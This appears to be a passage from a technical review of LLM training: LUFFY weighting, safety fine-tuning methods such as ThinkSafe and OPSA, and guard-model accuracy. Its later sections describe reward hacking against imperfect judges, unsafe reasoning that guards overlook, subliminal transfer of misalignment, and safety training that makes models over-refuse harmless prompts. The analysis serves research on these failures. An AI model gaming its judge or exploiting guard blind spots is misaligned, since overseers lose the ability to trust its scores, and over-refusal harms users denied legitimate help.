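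The difficulty is how to weight the teacher's tokens. Standard importance sampling would divide the policy's probability for each token by the teacher's. If the teacher writes "Fermat" with probability 0.5 and the policy with probability 0.001, the weight is 0.002. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1 for every token, so the weight is the policy's probability, 0.001. This lets them use existing datasets that lack the teacher's probabilities, and teachers that split text into tokens differently from the policy. But setting the probability to 1 would be correct only for a teacher that always writes the same trace. They also drop GRPO's limits on the weight for these tokens, because those limits are designed for weights near 1.

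With this weighting, the update to the raw score of a teacher's token is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the token. The update is tiny for words like "Fermat" and largest for tokens the policy already writes about half the time. Entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary GRPO, and an early lead in accuracy disappeared. LUFFY therefore replaces the weight $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi + 0.1)$, which changes the update to

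$$\frac{0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)}{(\pi+0.1)^2}.$$

For an advantage of 1, the updates compare with those of SFT as follows:

| Policy's probability for the token | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weighting | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| LUFFY | 0.010 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| SFT | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

LUFFY's update is largest for tokens with a probability of about 8%. For "Fermat", it is ten times larger than with the original weighting but still about a hundred times smaller than in SFT. LUFFY is therefore better suited to making uncommon steps common than to introducing steps the policy almost never takes. The constant 0.1 seems reasonable, since *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tried three values in its own reproduction and also chose 0.1.

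### Do mixed updates beat the usual sequence?

Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. LUFFY also used 41% fewer GPU hours than the two-stage approach. On a set of hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

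However, Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baseline. To save memory, training often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients. In one common configuration of the DeepSpeed library, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. A smaller bug gave short and long pieces equal weight. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software without the main bug, so the comparison had favoured them.

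LUFFY's successors combine the sources in other ways, and several reused the same weak baseline. The table compares them with the corrected sequence. The LUFFY and ReLIFT scores come from single runs by Limozin and colleagues, and those for the other mixed methods come from their original papers.

| Method | How it uses the teacher's traces | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then GRPO | Before reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
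| SFT only | Throughout | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| LUFFY | One in each group | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | SFT on problems the policy fails, between periods of reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | SFT and reinforcement learning losses in every batch | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | The policy continues the opening of a trace | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | SFT if every sample fails, otherwise GRPO | 52.7 | 21.5 |

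The ordinary sequence clearly performed better on both models. It beat even LUFFY's originally reported score of 50.1, and the version with 50 GRPO updates used about 45% less compute than LUFFY. SRFT scored slightly higher on science and general-knowledge questions, with 62.5 against the ordinary sequence's 59.9 when both were applied to Qwen.

Ding and colleagues also found mixed updates unreliable. HPT, which they call UPT, did better than other reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

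Most of these comparisons test the mixed methods without a cold start, so mixing might still help after one. Ding and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B after long SFT. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples raised its score from 76.9 to 78.1 and beat the mixed methods, one of which failed to converge stably. But the mixed-in traces were a subset of those already used for SFT, so the model had little new to learn from them. A stronger test would mix in new traces only for problems that the model still fails after its cold start.

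## Does the trade-off hold when the goal is safe behaviour?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A request for dangerous information has no stored answer to compare with, so developers use a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, as the verifier. They also have to check that the policy neither complies with harmful requests nor refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous, which researchers call *over-refusal*.

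Safety training can also damage other abilities. Huang and colleagues named this the *safety tax* in 2025. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, January 2026) applied guided self-generation to refusals. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and it should refuse. A frozen copy of the policy then writes its reasoning and a refusal. Harmless prompts get no instruction. The guard model Llama Guard 3-8B discards any response it classifies as unsafe, and the policy is trained on the rest by SFT, with the instruction removed from the harmful prompts.

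The policy's own accepted responses are the closest possible target in KL, but the instruction changes their proportions. Suppose half of the acceptable responses to a request are curt refusals and half are refusals with an explanation. If the instruction makes the curt ones three times as likely and leaves the others unchanged, the mix becomes 75% to 25%, which adds 0.13 to the KL. If it made both kinds more likely by the same factor, it would add nothing. An instruction can therefore make acceptable responses much more common with little distribution shift.

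The table compares ThinkSafe with STAR-1 (1,000 selected examples) and SafeChain (about 40,000), two datasets whose traces come from larger models. The first number in each cell is the safety average, which combines the harmful-response rate on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on a fourth, so lower is better. The second is average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | STAR-1 | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
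|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
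| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of the seven models. STAR-1 lowered reasoning scores by 3.3 points on the smallest Qwen model and by 1.0 to 3.2 points on the R1-Distill models, but didn't lower them on the other three Qwen models. Teacher-written safety data therefore doesn't always weaken reasoning, and self-written refusals sometimes do, since ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score by a point.

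STAR-1 also differs from ThinkSafe in its prompts, size and training settings. SafeChain is a closer match because ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's prompts. Training on SafeChain made the three larger Qwen models less safe, but part of ThinkSafe's advantage probably comes from the instruction to refuse rather than from which model wrote the text.

### Would plain mining have been enough?

Mining takes many draws in mathematics when the acceptance rate is very low. Safety often requires fewer. Before any of this training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to 68% of the requests in the HarmBench benchmark and Qwen3-8B to 35%, so a few draws should yield an acceptable response to many of the requests.

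Lee and colleagues tested responses sampled without the instruction, and Qwen3-8B's safety average got slightly worse, from 19.6 to 21.3. But they drew five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed the guard. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 meets this rule 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 only 3% of the time. The rule therefore removed most of the prompts the policy could have learned from. A fairer test of mining would keep any prompt with at least one accepted response, which would retain 97% of the prompts with an acceptance rate of 0.5.

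GRPO mines the policy's samples continuously, and it did improve safety. Lee and colleagues compared it with ThinkSafe and on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, using a guard's score as part of GRPO's reward:

| Method | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

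The KL term trains the policy to match the original model's full next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. With this term, generating the data once gave better safety than the online methods and nearly the same reasoning score, and it took at most a sixth of GRPO's time. The comparison covers only the smallest model.

### Is the teacher's style to blame?

Swapping training data between two models of similar size tests the effect of authorship more directly. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model each write safety data under a refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. Both models got worse at reasoning, and Qwen's score fell by 22.6 points. Qwen may partly have been imitating a worse model, because the R1 model is the weaker reasoner and its data included answers to harmless prompts. That can't explain the R1 model's decline,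 since Qwen is the stronger reasoner.

How far the training data is from the model's own writing still doesn't reliably predict how much its reasoning declines. The original Qwen3-1.7B had an average loss per token of about 0.44 on ThinkSafe's data and 2.0 on STAR-1's, yet training on STAR-1 didn't reduce that model's reasoning performance.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, kept the teachers' content but changed the style. They had the policy, the reasoning model s1.1-7B, rewrite each teacher-written trace and answer in its own words. If the rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

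| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered much of the reasoning performance lost with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT but only 3.4 points with STAR-1, and a loss of at least 9 points remained in every case. DirectRefusal repeats a short, fixed piece of reasoning and R1-ACT gives every trace the same three-step structure, whereas STAR-1 has no such template. Some of the benefit may therefore also come from breaking up a template that the policy would otherwise learn to use everywhere.

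Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning got worse as the trained model's answers to mathematics problems became less similar to the original model's. This is weak evidence that distribution shift causes the tax, since a model that has lost the ability to solve a problem will also write a different answer.

The training settings matter too. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but the drop was never more than 3.3 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Xie and colleagues updated all the model's weights, using a learning rate five times as high as Lee and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* sets how many independent directions it can have.

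### Refusing is easy to teach, judgement is harder

Training on only ten examples raised s1.1-7B's rate of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which ThinkSafe also assumes. But this training also made the model refuse many harmless prompts. Before training, it answered all the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark. It answered 30% after ten STAR-1 examples and 49% after the full 1,000. With R1-ACT, it answered 44% after ten examples of harmful requests and 81% after the full dataset, which includes harmless requests.

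A larger teacher doesn't reliably solve this problem. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had reasoning models write responses while shown a safety policy, removed the policy text, and trained students on the result. Safety gains did not rise steadily with the teacher's size or safety. Small teachers did more damage to students' general ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model roughly halved a 14-billion-parameter student's general scores.

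The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before training. When they gave an unsafe response, most further samples on the same request were often safe. Mining could use those safe samples if the guard can tell them apart from the unsafe ones.

### Grading the first few words

ThinkSafe gives every token of a refusal equal weight in training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that only a few tokens determine whether a model complies. They took 500 of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful requests and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of a copy given a safety instruction. The difference was largest within the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was also large on words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and on formatting marks.

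Their method, OPSA (published in May 2026), therefore adapts on-policy self-distillation. The teacher is frozen, and its privileged information is an instruction to refuse when the request is harmful and a different instruction, to answer fully without refusing, when it is harmless. The grades have little effect where teacher and student already agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ.

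There is no reference solution to show the teacher, so the wording of the instruction matters. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's *flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction changed the frozen model's response from unsafe to safe. They trained three models with each of three instructions. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful responses after training.

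This test is limited because it has only three points per model. Even if the flip rate predicted nothing, three instructions would fall in the predicted order one time in six, and the order was the same for all three models. The criterion also leaves out harmless requests, so an instruction to refuse everything could score very well. Fu and colleagues state that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but their detailed results show that it did. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of one set of harmless prompts after training with the weakest instruction, and about 24% after training with either of the stronger ones.

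In the main comparison, Fu and colleagues updated all the weights of five models. These are the averages, in percent:

| Training | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

On these averages, OPSA almost eliminated the safety tax. It improved on ThinkSafe by 3.0 points in reasoning and 4.0 points on a combined safety score. But over-refusal on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 4.6% with ThinkSafe to 11.9% with OPSA, and Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses slightly more often. The largest reasoning gain was 8.7 points on one programming test, compared with 1.5 points on MATH problems.

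Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the policy's own samples. But OPSA also instructs its teacher to be helpful on harmless requests, whereas ThinkSafe samples those responses without any instruction, and this may explain the difference in over-refusal. Models trained with ThinkSafe gave fewer harmful responses in Fu and colleagues' tests than in Lee and colleagues' original ones, but their reasoning scores fell further. Qwen3-0.6B lost 7.4 points, compared with 1.0 when Lee and colleagues trained it with LoRA, although the benchmarks differed.

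### What the guard lets through

Llama Guard 3-8B, the filter in ThinkSafe, detected only 54% of unsafe responses in tests that *RealGuard* (2026) reports. Suppose that 30% of the policy's unaided responses are unsafe and that the guard accepts every safe one. Unsafe responses would then make up 17% of the training set. If a refusal instruction first lowered the unsafe share of responses to 5%, their share of the training set would be 2.4%. Guidance therefore protects against the guard's mistakes as well as reducing the number of samples needed.

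Reasoning traces are harder to judge than final answers, because a model may work out how to do something harmful before refusing. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guards on 5,000 traces and answers that three large models had labelled by majority vote. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a guard catches most unsafe text and raises few false alarms. Llama Guard 3-8B scored 63 on traces and 66 on answers, while the best guard scored 84 on traces and 86 on answers. A judge that reads only the answer would let mining reinforce harmful reasoning, much as an answer checker passes faulty mathematical reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

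Both Lee and colleagues and Fu and colleagues also used Llama Guard to measure harmful responses after training. A policy that learned to write harmful text of a kind the guard overlooks would appear safe. This is less of a concern on HarmBench, where the guard's F1 score was 85 in the *RealGuard* tests, than for its overall results. OPSA doesn't filter its training responses, so the guard's errors affect it mainly through the choice of instruction.

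### When the policy learns to satisfy the judge

Repeated mining can turn occasional errors by the judge into *reward hacking*, where the policy earns higher scores without behaving better. Suppose that 60% of the policy's responses are bad but accepted, 30% are good and accepted, and 10% are rejected. GRPO gives both accepted kinds the same advantage, +0.1, but its updates favour the more common kind. If we treat each kind as a single response, the bad accepted one gains probability and the other two lose it, so the acceptance rate rises even though good responses become rarer.

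*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the same effect in a small neural policy. When responses that fool the verifier were common enough at the start, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout training, but when they were rarer, both rose during the period measured. Nobody can tell which is happening from the verifier's records alone, because they contain only its verdicts.

A better judge reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with one of two judges, and compared that judge's scores with those of a panel of stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time. When it was the judge, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its scores stayed close to the panel's.

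Removing the bad traces afterwards may not be enough. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of realistic training environments in which filtering out episodes of reward hacking did not prevent later misalignment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on traits that no judge could find in its text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers give a teacher the instruction "You love owls" and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any response that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction. The student often begins to name the owl as its favourite animal.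 Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass through numbers, code and reasoning traces in the same way.

They found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that the effect can occur without a shared base but is much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When they were Pythia models with different initial weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student absorbs a direction in the teacher's internal state, and that part of this direction has an effect only in that particular model.

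Useful skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters from about 27% to 59.8% when it had the same base model as the teacher. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%. Some of the benefit of a closely related teacher may therefore come from something other than the visible content of its traces.

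*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared under full fine-tuning, which updates all the student's weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Five months later, Feng and colleagues revised the first finding by showing that full fine-tuning did transmit a preference when there was much more data. With 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with LoRA of rank 1. Penalties on the size of the weight changes also strengthened the effect, so it isn't peculiar to LoRA. In a related experiment with preference pairs, a larger $\beta$ in DPO strengthened the transfer of a hidden preference. Settings that keep a policy close to its starting point may therefore limit forgetting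 while making hidden traits easier to pass on.

On-policy distillation can still transfer misalignment from teacher to student, even though the student writes all the text. Askin and colleagues made a model misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful responses, then had it grade a student's responses to harmless prompts. The student, which started as a copy of the model from before that fine-tuning, became more strongly misaligned than it did under SFT on the teacher's text. Training with an aligned teacher also had a broad effect, restoring the student's alignment.

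This complicates the choice of teacher. In Li, Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a student learned well from a version of itself that had received more reinforcement learning. If that extra training had also taught the teacher to exploit its judge, the shared base model would make that behaviour easier to pass on. A teacher from another family would probably transmit less of it, but its traces would differ more from the student's own. Developers who choose a related teacher need to test the teacher's behaviour, because inspecting the training text may not reveal the problem.
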